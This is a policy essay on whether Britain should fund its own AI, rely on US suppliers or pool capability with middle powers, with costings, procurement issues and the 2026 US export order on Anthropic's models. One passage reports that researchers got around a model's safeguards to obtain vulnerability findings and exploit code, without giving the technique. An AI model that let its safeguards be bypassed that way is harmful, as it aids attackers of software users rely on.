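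The advocates may be right even though their companies could profit. Suppliers also know things that officials don't, such as how long a data centre waits for a grid connection. Self-interest is more likely to distort their advice on how much to spend and on what. The executives ask for infrastructure their companies could supply, contracts they could win, and faster procurement. An official reading the letter should also ask what it would cost to train hospital staff to switch models, or to run a free open-weight model, since vendors earn less from either.

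Some groups with no product to sell also share the worry about dependence, including ARTICLE 19 and the University of Surrey academics. *What the UK government should do on AI and tech policy* (2026), from the foreign-policy institute Chatham House, broadly agrees and urges ministers to build the national strengths and alliances that give a middle power leverage. These groups provide respectable support for the diagnosis, but the £20 billion still needs a costing.

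### Seven weeks of Amazon's spending

One objection is that Britain can't spend enough to make a difference. The executives' programme comes to £4 billion a year. In February 2026 Amazon told investors to expect about $200 billion (roughly £150 billion) of capital spending that year, much of it on AI. At that rate, Amazon would spend as much as the whole five-year British programme in seven weeks. Its main rivals are spending on a comparable scale. The University of Surrey paper calls competing head-to-head with the United States and China "all but impossible".

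Advocates reply that they aren't trying to compete on scale. According to Compare the Cloud's *UK AI Plans Fall Short Without Backing Home Firms, Warns UKAI*, Flagg defines sovereignty as control and resilience rather than self-sufficiency. This is a good answer on security, because a backup can be small if it only has to cover essential services, as the Leeds hospital's emergency generator does when it keeps the operating theatres lit.

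It does, however, make £20 billion harder to justify, because a modest aim may need much less money. Suppose British hospitals wrote 20 million discharge letters a year and one server with eight AI chips could draft a letter every second. A year has about 31.5 million seconds, so a single server could in principle draft them all. A hundred servers would leave ample room for busy mornings and breakdowns, and at perhaps £400,000 each they would cost £40 million. Even a hundred services of that size would need £4 billion of equipment, a fifth of the executives' total. These are rough assumptions that leave out electricity and staff, and AI agents that work for hours on cyber defence or software would need far more computing than letters do. But officials could do this sum properly for each essential service, and should before settling on a total.

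The resilience argument doesn't apply when the aim is profit. A British company that sells general models is at a serious disadvantage because its rivals spend more and customers can easily try an American model instead. British companies have a better chance in markets where the largest model doesn't automatically win, such as the one Cosine has chosen. Its software can run inside a customer's own systems without an internet connection, IT Brief UK reports, which suits defence firms that aren't allowed to send their code abroad. It also handles COBOL and Ada, old programming languages that much of Britain's banking and defence still relies on and that, according to The Next Web, most AI tools handle badly.

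## The case for being a good customer

When AI drafts a discharge letter for a patient in Leeds, she benefits if the letter is right and her doctor has more time for her. The model's nationality doesn't directly affect her. Some people conclude that Britain should get the best AI into use quickly, wherever it comes from, and concentrate on bargaining over the terms. IPPR, which disagrees, describes a camp that thinks Britain can't compete and should accept dependence.

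The Tony Blair Institute, the former Prime Minister's think tank, made a more careful version of the argument in January 2026. The Institute argued that AI creates value when people use it in products and services, and that most countries will earn far more from wide use than from competing to train frontier models. By its figures, the United States hosts about 75 per cent of the world's AI compute and China 15 per cent, leaving about 10 per cent for all other countries.

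The Institute thinks governments should not rent everything and should have enough compute at home to run models for hospitals, courts, borders and national security during an outage or an export dispute. It also wants them to adapt open-weight models to local needs, build up national datasets, and help AI companies raise money from pension funds. In his foreword, Blair writes that a country gains leverage by becoming indispensable in specific parts of the AI stack. Kendall said something similar three months later. The Institute differs from the Council mainly in priority, because it worries most about a country that fails to use the best systems, while the Council worries most about one that only buys them.

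The Institute also distinguishes good dependence from bad. If the Leeds hospital helps to develop its letter-writing system, and its staff can test and alter the system, the Institute would call this "maker dependence". If the hospital buys a finished product that nobody there can inspect or change, that is "taker dependence", and the hospital can easily end up in a contract it can't leave.

The paper thanks staff at Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic for their advice, and all three companies would sell more if governments followed the paper's recommendations. The Institute has also received large donations from the foundation of Larry Ellison, whose company Oracle sells cloud computing. But British ministers, who don't sell AI, say similar things. Leong told Baroness Kidron that being at the forefront of adoption "means working with the companies that are leading the way".

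### How a country gains from AI it did not make

The economic argument starts with specialisation. Britain has a limited number of good AI engineers, and while they build one thing they can't build another. Suppose 200 of them could spend a year either on a general model that saved the country £30 million in fees to American companies, or on hospital software that earned £100 million. The country would do better to build the software, pay the fees and keep the other £70 million. David Ricardo made the same point about cloth and wine in 1817, and it holds even if the engineers would have built a good model. The argument assumes that the American companies keep selling, and it leaves out what the engineers would have learned from building the model, which might have made the next one more profitable.

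History gives the argument some support. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues that countries pulled ahead in past industrial revolutions mainly by spreading new technologies through their economies. Germany led the world in chemicals before the First World War, for example, but the United States did better by putting machine tools and standard parts into factories of every kind.

A country that insists on its own AI may also have to use a worse model. If a British model's drafts of the 20 million discharge letters imagined earlier each needed one more minute of correction than an American model's, the corrections would take about 330,000 more hours a year, the full-time work of some 200 doctors. No budget would show this as support for British AI, because the effect would be slightly longer waits for patients.

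How much a hospital loses by using a second-best model depends heavily on the task. Once a model drafts routine letters as well as a doctor needs, a better one adds little, and the Institute itself points out that open-weight models are rapidly catching up with closed ones. A second-best model might be a much greater disadvantage when the hospital is trying to find flaws in its software before attackers do.

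The last part of the argument is that the customer can keep most of the gain. If a model saves a doctor five minutes on each letter, that time is worth about £4 at £50 an hour. If the supplier charges 20p a letter, the hospital keeps 95 per cent of the benefit. The economist William Nordhaus estimated in 2004 that American innovators had kept only about 2 per cent of the value of their innovations over the previous half-century, and that most of the rest had gone to consumers.

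Nordhaus's figure is an average across industries, and in many of them rivals could soon copy a good idea. AI may be different, because few companies can afford to train a frontier model. A supplier with no serious rival could charge £3 a letter and the hospital would still pay, but most of the gain would leave the country. Gains that stay in Britain may also be shared very unequally. Carsten Jung of IPPR complained in April that policy was speeding up AI adoption without regard to where it was leading, and that the benefits might never reach most people.

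### What adoption might be worth

Small trials of AI can show much larger gains than estimates for the whole economy do. A pilot of Google's Gemini model in Northern Ireland helped save teachers an average of ten hours a week, according to ITPro's *Google DeepMind partners with UK government to boost AI research*.

The Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR), the government's independent forecaster, estimated in November 2025 that AI would add 0.2 percentage points to productivity growth by 2030. It assumed that adoption would grow gradually, according to the business website Resultsense (2025). Bloomberg's *AI May Help Britain's Economy, But Not Soon Enough for Labour* (2025) reported that the lift could reach 0.8 points within ten years. The OBR called the effect highly uncertain and expected most of it in the second half of the decade. Models have improved much in the year since, so the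 forecasters may have been too cautious about the timing.

The British economy produces about £3 trillion a year. If AI were adding 0.8 percentage points to annual growth, being a year behind in adopting it would leave Britain about £24 billion a year poorer for as long as it stayed behind. At 0.2 points, the delay would cost about £6 billion a year. Even the lower figure exceeds the £4 billion a year that the technology executives want for British AI, which explains why people in this camp care so much about speed.

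But the comparison is an argument only against policies that slow adoption. The government could fund a British model and still let every hospital use an American one. The £24 billion is a reason not to make public bodies wait for British products, but it has little bearing on whether to fund those products.

Other estimates are much larger. BCG, a consultancy that advises companies on adopting AI, has put Britain's opportunity at £1 trillion. BCG multiplies the expected rise in labour productivity by the economy's existing output to get the increase in GDP once adoption is complete, then scales that increase to produce a figure for each of ten years. If the £1 trillion is the sum of those ten figures, it averages £100 billion a year, or about 3 per cent of GDP. The result depends on how fast and how fully British organisations adopt AI, which is what the policy is supposed to change.

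### Ways to keep the supply coming

These gains will last only as long as the supply does, so the Tony Blair Institute wants governments to sign multi-year agreements directly with frontier developers. Each agreement would reserve a minimum amount of compute for priority services, keep prices stable, rule out interruptions, provide emergency access and allow the government to audit the system.

A contract like this protects a hospital from a developer that wants to triple its price, or to serve richer customers first when chips are scarce. It offers much less protection if the US government orders the developer to stop supplying the hospital. An American company will obey its own government, and commercial contracts commonly excuse a supplier that stops because the law requires it. Even if the company were clearly in breach, compensation would arrive years later, too late to help the hospital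 produce that day's letters.

A copy of the model hosted in a British data centre would keep working if an undersea cable broke, and patients' records would stay in the country. Somebody abroad could still switch it off if the developer runs the copy or the software has to check its licence with the developer's head office. Hosting also doesn't guarantee access to the next version, so a hospital might keep its model and still fall further behind every few months.

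American law would also still apply to an American operator. Computer Weekly reported that a minister told Parliament in March 2026 that his department had made no central assessment of what the CLOUD Act meant for UK government data. Narayan wrote a month later that the government had considered the Act when it approved certain transfers of personal data to the United States, which is a narrower question. Alwin Magimay of PA Consulting told SC Media UK that domestic hosting, open-weight models and systems designed to switch suppliers can give a business "operational sovereignty, but not strategic sovereignty". The business can run its own affairs, but companies in another country still control the most capable models.

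A customer could go further and negotiate a right to keep running the model if the supply ended. A trusted third party in Britain would hold a sealed copy of the trained parameters and release it if the developer went bankrupt or withdrew the service. Companies already make such arrangements, known as escrow, for ordinary software. Frontier developers would probably resist, since the parameters are their most valuable secret and a thief could do great damage with them. The US government could also forbid their export.

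Britain would need its own chips and staff to run the copy, which would gradually become outdated. It might write good discharge letters for a year or two if someone gave it the names of new drugs, but it could be nearly useless for cyber defence within months. Open-weight models usually come with this kind of right already, which makes them attractive to a careful buyer.

Buying from several suppliers, and practising switching between them as CETaS recommends, protects Britain against one company's failure or greed, but not against the US government if all the suppliers are American. Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* lists hedging, or using AI from several countries, as one of four strategies for middle powers. Another is aligning with the US or China, which Britain has so far done more than hedging.

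A **government-to-government agreement** is the only one of these measures aimed directly at the danger of a foreign government cutting off supply. The White House's *Memorandum of Understanding between the Government of the United States of America* and the British government, a technology agreement signed in September 2025, includes plans to promote exports of chips, data centres and models, and to bring the two countries' AI security institutes closer together. British officials could appeal to it if Washington cut off a model, but could not enforce it.

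The agreement has also had a difficult first year. According to Kirkwood (2026) in *The UK-US Tech Deal Exposes the Limits of Britain's AI Ambitions*, it fell through almost immediately over farm products, online safety rules and digital taxes. Talks restarted in February, but the two sides still disagree about safety rules and tax. Washington objects to Britain's Digital Services Tax, which takes 2 per cent of what the largest firms earn from British users of search engines, social media and online marketplaces. It has threatened 100 per cent tariffs on countries that introduce such taxes, and Burnham's government has said it is willing to discuss Britain's. Secure access may therefore depend partly on Britain changing its own tax and safety laws.

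Smaller partners ask for less but can also offer less. The Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 12 November, covers compute, defence and AI security. Norway has plenty of hydropower for data centres but no frontier developer, so it could help Britain run models but not obtain the best ones.

### What Britain has agreed with the companies

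Before it was abolished, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) signed a series of memoranda with AI companies. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the then Technology Secretary, Peter Kyle, signed DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and Anthropic on AI opportunities* (2025) on 13 February 2025. They agreed to explore how AI could improve online public services and to continue Anthropic's research with the AI Security Institute. They also intended to look at "securing the supply chain for advanced AI", but gave no details.

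The main visible result is an assistant for GOV.UK, which DSIT chose Anthropic to help build and pilot. It will begin by helping people find work and training.

DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and NVIDIA on AI* (2025) followed in June. It concerns the use of AI in communications networks and involves British universities. On 21 July, the government published DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and OpenAI on AI opportunities* (2025), which is broader and vaguer. Under it, OpenAI "may" take part in AI Growth Zones, develop research infrastructure in Britain and share more technical information with the AI Security Institute. The government was already a customer of OpenAI. According to DSIT's announcement, officials were using GPT-4o in a tool called Consult, which sorts the public's responses to consultations in minutes instead of weeks.

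Britain got its most specific terms from Google. DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind on AI opportunities* (2025), published on 11 December, gives British scientists priority access to several of the company's research tools, including AlphaGenome, which analyses DNA, and WeatherNext, which forecasts the weather. It also gives the AI Security Institute priority access to frontier models. The memorandum runs for 36 months, until around the end of 2028, and creates no financial commitments on either side.

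The Anthropic, OpenAI and Google memoranda are voluntary and not legally binding. None sets a price, commits the company to uninterrupted service or gives Britain the right to keep a model. They have probably helped officials and companies get to know each other, and the AI Security Institute's access is valuable, but they are not the kind of contract the Tony Blair Institute recommends.

Britain's other gains from the companies have been mixed. Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI, Google and CoreWeave announced a combined £31 billion of investment alongside the American deal, mostly for AI infrastructure, but Kirkwood reports that some of the pledges have since been abandoned. *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic back £100m UK AI biosecurity lab* (Koopman, 2026) reports that in October 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic offered up to £200 million in credits for their models to a new government laboratory, which has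 a budget of £100 million and will watch for biological threats. The credits presumably cost the companies less than their face value to provide, and scientists who build their methods around them may find it hard to stop using the models when the free credits run out.

Other governments' deals give some idea of what a large customer can get. OpenAI's *Expanding AI access and cyber defense* describes a multi-year deal, agreed with the American government in September 2026, that waives a licence fee of $15 per user per month and halves the price of usage. In December, OpenAI's *Expanding AI access for California's public servants* announced similar terms. California has nearly 40 million people, far fewer than Britain. On the same terms, a million British public employees would save $180 million a year in licence fees alone. OpenAI may be more generous to its own country and home state than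 to Britain, and a low price would not make access secure, but British negotiators could at least ask for similar terms.

### When switching gets harder

An obvious objection is that customers lose their bargaining power. Before the Leeds hospital signs its first contract, five suppliers may compete for it. Once it has built its work around one of them, switching might cost £2 million in new connections, safety checks and training. The supplier could then charge almost £400,000 a year more than its rivals over a five-year renewal, and staying would still be cheaper for the hospital.

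This has already happened with older technology. In June 2026 the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Rewiring the state* found the public sector dependent on a few large providers, such as Palantir, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud business. The MPs thought the government "worryingly comfortable" with this. Stan (2026) reported in *Britain's US cloud habit is now a billion-pound risk* that nearly every public body in Britain relies on the big American cloud companies.

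The Tony Blair Institute reasonably proposes making sure that switching suppliers will be cheap before signing a contract. It would require suppliers to use open interfaces and let customers export their data and models in widely used formats. If that cut the hospital's switching cost to £500,000, the supplier could overcharge by only £100,000 a year. The Institute would also have public bodies buy together, because a supplier can afford to lose one hospital's business but not the whole NHS's.

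Models are in some ways easier to replace than payroll systems, because their instructions are mostly in plain English. That advantage shrinks as hospitals start to use AI agents that book appointments, order tests and keep a memory of past work, because a hospital that switches models has to rebuild each connection.

Regulators can help too. Narayan told Onwurah that the Competition and Markets Authority had announced an investigation of Microsoft's business software under its new powers over digital markets. He also said a new team in the Government Digital Service was gathering data on where public bodies spend their technology money and which suppliers they depend on.

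The team has a lot to do. The public sector spends more than £26 billion a year on digital technology, which ought to be enough to get good terms. But a senior DSIT official told the Commons committee that there was "serious fragmentation" in the spending, and a supplier that negotiates separately with hundreds of hospitals and councils never has to bargain over the whole sum.

Many public bodies also give up their bargaining power at the start, when it is greatest, by signing contracts without finding out what a rival would offer. They have signed more than 280 AI contracts without any competitive process since Labour took office in 2024, according to Good Law Project's *Public bodies hand out AI deals for £500m without competition* (2026), which used data from the procurement firm Sell to State. Some may have had good reasons, such as urgency or a product that only one company makes.

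## The case for pooling AI capability with other countries

Some researchers think countries, like hospitals that buy together, can bargain harder as a group. IPPR argued in November 2026 that even with ambitious reform, Britain was unlikely to control a "chokepoint" in the AI supply chain on its own and would continue to depend on American frontier models. It said the best way to manage that dependence was to work with middle powers that had real capability to pool, and that together these countries could become indispensable.

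IPPR accepts that Britain can't replace the American models. Like Kendall in April, it wants other countries to depend on Britain in return, but it doubts that Britain can achieve this alone. Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) had similarly argued in October that other middle powers increasingly saw the need to cooperate and that Britain should help them do it.

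### What makes a chokepoint

A chokepoint is a stage in a supply chain that one company or country controls and others can't quickly bypass. The Austrian foreign-policy institute oiip says a country that loses one oil supplier can usually find another, whereas several layers of the AI stack have only one or two suppliers and no near-term substitute.

The standard example is the Dutch company ASML, the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits on chips. Each machine costs well over €150 million. The Dutch government has blocked their export to China since 2019, which held Chinese chipmakers back for years.

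But the Dutch acted under American pressure. ASML's machines contain American technology, including a light source from California, which gives Washington leverage over the company too. A country that hosts a chokepoint may therefore not be free to use it as it likes.

The value of chokepoints also depends on how AI develops. *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (Winter-Levy et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment paper, looks at how fast the best models improve and at the "frontier premium", the gap between them and cheap alternatives. If the gap stays small, the Leeds hospital can switch to an open-weight model and Britain has little need for a threat. If progress is fast and the gap is large, the United States can ration its best models and has a reason to, and a country with nothing to offer may go without. Leverage is therefore most valuable in this worst case, although the Carnegie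 researchers think it is useful in almost every case.

### Would a supplier give way?

If Washington cut off the model that drafts the hospital's letters, there are four things Britain could plausibly withhold in return. The effect of withholding each would depend partly on how soon the Americans felt the loss and how soon they could find a replacement.

Arm's chip designs come closest. Nvidia, Amazon, Google and Microsoft use them in processors for their data centres. British export controls can also apply to them. The Financial Times reported in 2022 that Arm had not sold its most advanced server designs to the Chinese company Alibaba, because it expected Britain and the United States to refuse permission.

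Britain could seriously damage American companies by withholding Arm's designs, but not soon enough to help a hospital that had just lost access to its AI model. Arm licenses its designs, often for many years, and Nvidia said in 2022 that it held a 20-year licence. Chips already in data centres would keep running. Customers would miss the next generation of designs, perhaps in two or three years, and by then some would have moved to RISC-V, a free alternative.

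**Research talent** is harder still to withhold, because a democracy can't stop its scientists from taking jobs abroad. Researchers in Toronto and Montreal did much of the work behind modern AI, but the Council on Foreign Relations' *Canada's AI Playbook* describes how American companies bought the resulting ventures and hired the people. Canada got little leverage from this talent. The British government can ask for something in return when a company opens a laboratory in London, but threatening to close such laboratories would mostly drive the researchers to California.

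Losing access to NHS data would hurt a company that makes medical AI. ai@cam's *UK needs clearer vision on AI sovereignty* (2025) also points to the NHS as a place to prove that AI systems work in the real world. A developer might cut its prices or share its profits in exchange for access to the data and the hospitals. It probably wouldn't defy its own government, since general models don't depend on British scans and the company could go to American hospitals or another national health service. If Britain withdrew access, British patients would lose whatever the research might have found.

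Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, credit the AI Security Institute with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in frontier models before their release, but point out that it has no legal power to make companies share their models and relies on goodwill. If the institute refused to test a model, the developer would lose some expert help but could still release it, and Britain would lose its early view of what the model can do. Washington has asked laboratories to hold back new models from the institute, which suggests that the US government thinks it can manage without British testing.

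None of the four would be likely to get the hospital's model back, so IPPR seems right about Britain on its own. All four still have some value in a negotiation, where a country gains by being useful, without having to threaten anyone.

### What the partners have, and what they might want

Other middle powers have more leverage than Britain. *Middle power AI agency* (2026), from the Washington think tank Brookings, lists lithography machines, optics, silicon wafers and high-bandwidth memory among the goods that Europe, Japan and South Korea supply to the American technology industry. High-bandwidth memory sits beside the processor in an AI chip and feeds it data. South Korean companies make most of it, and Nvidia could not finish its chips without it. Losing that supply would hurt within months, much sooner than losing Arm's next design.

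Brookings nevertheless advises against using these positions to apply pressure, because that would invite the confrontation that middle powers want to avoid. It would rather make the mutual dependence visible, so that everyone has a reason for restraint. In practice the difference may be small, because an American official who knows that Korean memory goes into every Nvidia chip already understands Korea's leverage.

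It is harder to see why the others would use their leverage on Britain's behalf. ASML's sales matter a great deal to the Netherlands, and a Dutch minister would need a strong reason to risk them for Britain. Brookings proposes a coalition built around Japan, South Korea and the European Union (EU), and lists Britain with Canada, India, Australia and the Nordic countries as countries that could join "over time". Members would get access to shared computers and inventions in return for what they put in. Britain would have to contribute money, orders, researchers or testing, and its four assets look more useful for this purpose than for making threats.

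Testing may be the best capability to pool. Cavanaugh and Camilleri count ten other countries that have set up bodies like the AI Security Institute, often with British help. If a dozen governments agreed that their hospitals and ministries would buy only models that had passed a common test, a developer that refused to take part would lose all those customers. Britain could supply much of the testing expertise.

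### Computers, models and orders

Governments could share computers, and the EU has the largest scheme. On 30 July 2026 the European Commission invited bids to build up to seven AI "gigafactories", which are very large computing centres. The EU and national governments would provide up to €10 billion, and they hope private investors will add at least €20 billion. Canada is an example of why scale is needed. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, its government has committed C$2 billion to computing, while Meta is putting C$13 billion into a single data centre there.

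Britain has limited access to Europe's shared computing power. It joined EuroHPC, Europe's supercomputing partnership, in 2024, and the next year won a place in a programme that gives users in Britain remote access to European AI supercomputers. Neither arrangement promised time on the gigafactories. Britain would probably have to negotiate and pay for that, but Chatham House reported in August that the EU members paying attention to Britain were focused on unfinished agreements on carbon trading, food standards and young people's right to live abroad. The change of Prime Minister had already postponed a summit planned for 22 July.

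Countries could also develop models jointly. Brookings suggests sharing the largest training runs and letting each country build its own products on the result. The joint work would focus on AI for factories, power grids, railways and hospitals, where American companies are less entrenched than in general models. It could begin with Noetra, a Japanese venture with 44 investors that is developing models for robots and industry. Digital Journal's *Canada and Germany show what a middle-power AI bet looks like* (2026) presents those two countries' own AI alliance as an example for others of their size.

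Pooling may not be cheap. Brookings thinks a credible programme would need several hundred billion dollars over several years, from public and private sources. If Britain, the EU, Japan, South Korea and Canada split $300 billion over five years in proportion to national income, Britain's share would be about an eighth, or roughly £5.6 billion a year. That is more than the £4 billion a year that the technology executives want for British AI, but Britain would have the use of a programme about eight times the size of its contribution.

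Joint purchasing would need much less new money. Public authorities in the EU already spend about €2 trillion a year on goods, services and building work, 200 times the public money on offer for the gigafactories. Brookings proposes that participating governments commit a fixed share of their spending in certain fields and open it to one another's companies. The British firm with the lung cancer model could then bid for guaranteed orders in Osaka and Munich as well as Leeds, and a bank might lend against those orders before the firm delivered anything. World trade rules limit how far governments can favour particular countries' suppliers, but allow exceptions for security.

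Some advocates of cooperation would leave building the models to the Americans. Leicht and Ball (2026) argue in *The Race Worth Winning* that middle powers can compete, and even lead, in adapting frontier AI to their governments and economies. Wired-Gov's *Middle Powers Must Win the AI Deployment Race* (2026) makes a similar case for Britain and Canada working together. The Tony Blair Institute would have middle powers contribute to shared open-source tools, data and benchmarks, so that no one country or company sets the rules. If a hospital in Toronto had already tested a letter-writing model on 10,000 patients, a hospital in Leeds could start with those results and test only what was different locally. This kind of pooling costs little and could start next year. It would make both hospitals better customers, but would do nothing to protect their access to the model.

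### Airbus, CERN and Galileo

Advocates' favourite example of European countries pooling expensive technology is Airbus. Brookings attributes Airbus's success to capital, binding orders from airlines, and a company responsible for delivering the aircraft. It contrasts Airbus with Gaia-X, a European cloud project that had little capital and no single party responsible for a product. After years of work on standards, Gaia-X had not produced a rival to the American cloud companies.

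The British government pulled out of Airbus in 1969, before the first aircraft had flown. Hawker Siddeley, a British manufacturer, stayed on at its own risk to make the wings because the partners needed its expertise. Britain returned as a full partner in 1979 with a 20 per cent share, which BAE Systems sold in 2006. Airbus still builds wings in north Wales. British expertise has kept that work in the country for more than fifty years, but the profits from the shareholding have gone elsewhere since the sale.

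CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, has worked since 1954 for different reasons. Its members pay roughly in proportion to national income, share one site, and publish what they find. They rarely fight over who owns a discovery because a new particle has no immediate commercial value. A shared AI model would be commercially valuable from the start and might also help with cyberattacks, so its owners would have much more to fight over. CERN would be a better pattern for shared research on testing and safety than for building a product.

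Galileo, the EU's satellite navigation system, shows how a country can lose access to a shared project it helped build. Britain had put in about £1.2 billion, and British companies had built important parts of the satellites. After the vote to leave the EU, Britain was shut out of the secure parts of the project under rules it had accepted as a member. Its companies could no longer bid for the sensitive contracts, and its government lost the assured access it had expected to have to an encrypted signal for armed forces and emergency services. Ministers set aside £92 million to study a British replacement that might have cost up to £5 billion, then dropped the plan in 2020.

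Anyone in Britain with a phone can still use Galileo's open signal, but Britain lost the secure service and its say in the design. The Council fears much the same loss in AI. If Britain joined a shared model project, its negotiators would want to agree in advance what a departing member could keep, preferably a copy of the model and the right to run it rather than a refund.

### Divided partners, slow projects

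Pooling AI capability depends on the member countries agreeing with each other. In March, Chatham House (2026) argued that misaligned interests made international coordination on AI close to impossible, and that governments should prepare to act after a crisis. That paper was about global governance of AI, including the United States and China, so a smaller group might do better. Even so, France at first opposed the EU joining Pax Silica, an American-led alliance on AI supply chains, and European governments compete to host the computers and get the jobs.

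Washington may also try to divide the middle powers. Brookings describes a draft State Department letter, reported by Reuters in August, that warned countries they could not combine Pax Silica with "duplicative initiatives" whose expectations conflicted with America's. The immediate target was a Chinese organisation, but the wording could also cover a group formed by middle powers. Reuters could not establish whether the letter would be sent.

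Britain has a particular difficulty because it wants to be close to both sides. Chatham House's *What the Burnham government should do in its foreign policy* (2026) recommends building "coalitions of the willing", including during Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies. In December, Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) urged Britain to use the same presidency to seek global guardrails against losing control of AI, which would need American and Chinese support. Britain might therefore be asking the United States for help while organising other countries to depend on it less.

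Britain was not among the six countries that signed the Paris Call on AI safety and security on 9 November: Canada, France, Finland, Norway, the Netherlands and Bahrain (Prime Minister of Canada, *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security*, 2026). Companies including Anthropic, OpenAI, Mistral and Cohere joined them (Nichols, *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*, 2026). Three days later, Britain signed its own statement with Norway. Britain may have lost little by not joining the Paris Call, because a declaration does not add computing capacity.

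Delay is a more serious problem. The EU announced its gigafactory plan in February 2025, took 17 months to invite bids, and expects the first centres to start operating around mid-2028. Noetra is aiming for its main robotics model around 2030. Airbus needed about three decades to overtake Boeing. If a committee took two years to agree on the design of a general model, the design would be obsolete by then. Partners would do better to share things that go out of date slowly, such as power supplies, buildings, test methods and purchasing agreements, and to choose the models late.

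The remaining worry is that Britain would exchange one dependence for several. That depends on how the partners divide the work. Suppose there are five, each with an independent 5 per cent chance of pulling out in a given year. If the Leeds hospital's service needs all five, because one supplies the chips, another the data centre and so on, the chance of losing it that year is about 23 per cent. If any one of the five could run the whole service alone, the chance is about one in three million.

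Real partners would fall somewhere between the two, and their risks are linked. Noetra plans to use about 27,500 Nvidia chips, and computing centres in Europe and Britain also rely on Nvidia. Even if five countries each held a copy of the hospital's model, they could all still need US government approval to buy replacement chips.

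## Could Britain be cut off from foreign AI?

On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off every foreign user of its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, released three days earlier. The two are versions of the same model, and Anthropic sold Fable 5 to the public with strong safeguards against misuse. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and is exceptionally good at finding weaknesses in software, so Anthropic limited access to a small group of trusted organisations called Project Glasswing.

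The order arrived at 5.21 p.m. US eastern time, 10.21 on a Friday night in Britain, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). It covered "any foreign national, whether inside or outside the United States", including Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company could not reliably check its users' nationality on the spot, so it switched off both models for everyone, Americans included. Its other models kept working.

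### The order and how it ended

The order was an export control, which governments normally use to keep weapons and advanced machinery from rivals. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a law firm's guide for clients, calls it an escalation in the American use of such controls. Digital Applied (2026), a marketing agency and so a weaker authority on law, says the government used an "is informed" notice under the Export Control Reform Act. Such a notice tells one company that a particular product now needs an individual export licence. The Commerce Department can send it without first writing a general rule, which would explain how the order took effect the same evening. American export law also treats giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export, which is probably why the order covered staff in San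 Francisco.

The letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic later established that Amazon researchers had found a way round Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify several software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit a flaw. The company tested weaker models that were already available and found they could do the same. Semafor's *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* gives another motive, the suspicion that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. Some members of Congress doubted that the Commerce Department had a consistent policy and, according to Rep. Liccardo's office, asked what "principled distinctions, if any" it was drawing among advanced models. None of these concerns had much to do with Britain, so better relations with Washington might not have spared British users.

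Anthropic got the order lifted by negotiating. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a new filter that blocks the Amazon technique more than 99 per cent of the time but also blocks more harmless programming requests. The company also promised the US government expanded early access to important new models, quick warnings about misuse, and staff and computing for joint research. On 26 June the government restored access to Mythos 5 for a set of American organisations. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day, about 18 days after it was withdrawn. At that point Anthropic was still talking to officials about access for its other Glasswing partners, including foreign ones.

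Most British customers probably lost little. Fable 5 had been on sale for three days, so few could have built much on it, and they could go back to Opus 4.8, an earlier Anthropic model. If the Leeds hospital had been using an older model for its discharge letters, it would not have been affected. A British bank that had just started using Mythos 5 to search its own systems for security flaws would have lost more, because Anthropic thought no other model was as good at finding them.

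OpenAI's customers had a similar wait. On 25 June, while Fable 5 was still unavailable, Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported that the White House had asked the company to give its next model, GPT-5.6, only to a small set of government-approved partners at first. OpenAI agreed, although no export order required it to. *The Digital Sovereignty Brief #4* (Information Matters, 2026) reports that the limit ended after twelve days.

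Such waits may become routine. Fortune (2026) reports that an executive order of 2 June lets the government review powerful new models for up to 30 days before launch, under a voluntary framework that it had not published by early August.

### Keeping new models from British testers

The AI Security Institute helped test Fable 5's safeguards before the June release, but it had not seen Mythos 5.1 when Anthropic released that model to approved partners on 1 September. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*, the Financial Times reported that this was the first time a developer had kept a major model from the institute before launch, and that comparable American organisations had received Mythos 5.1. British officials feared that American companies were turning protectionist. In IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos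 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, a Cabinet Office spokesperson replied that the institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra only the week before.

A likely explanation came out on 24 September, when Politico reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give the institute new models until the US government had tested them. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). An American official told Politico that the White House wanted to secure US systems before sharing models with partners, and that this had been its policy "with every new frontier model". If so, the policy had not stopped the institute from testing GPT-6 Astra before release, perhaps because the US government had tested it first.

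Kelly (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* that Anthropic had by then declined to submit two models in a month. Even a short delay matters to the institute because a developer can fix a dangerous flaw much more easily before a model goes on sale.

On 11 October, 17 days after Politico revealed the request, the Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had reversed it, according to a Reuters summary in The Straits Times, *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). Butcher (2026), in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*, called this a big win for Britain. The reversal allows American companies to share their models with the institute but doesn't require them to.

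Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute was more pessimistic in September. He argued that Washington increasingly treats its lead in AI as a security asset, and called any British strategy that relies on the institute for more than two years "unserious". The October reversal is weak evidence against his view, though the two-year period he gave has barely begun.

### What the Commons committee found

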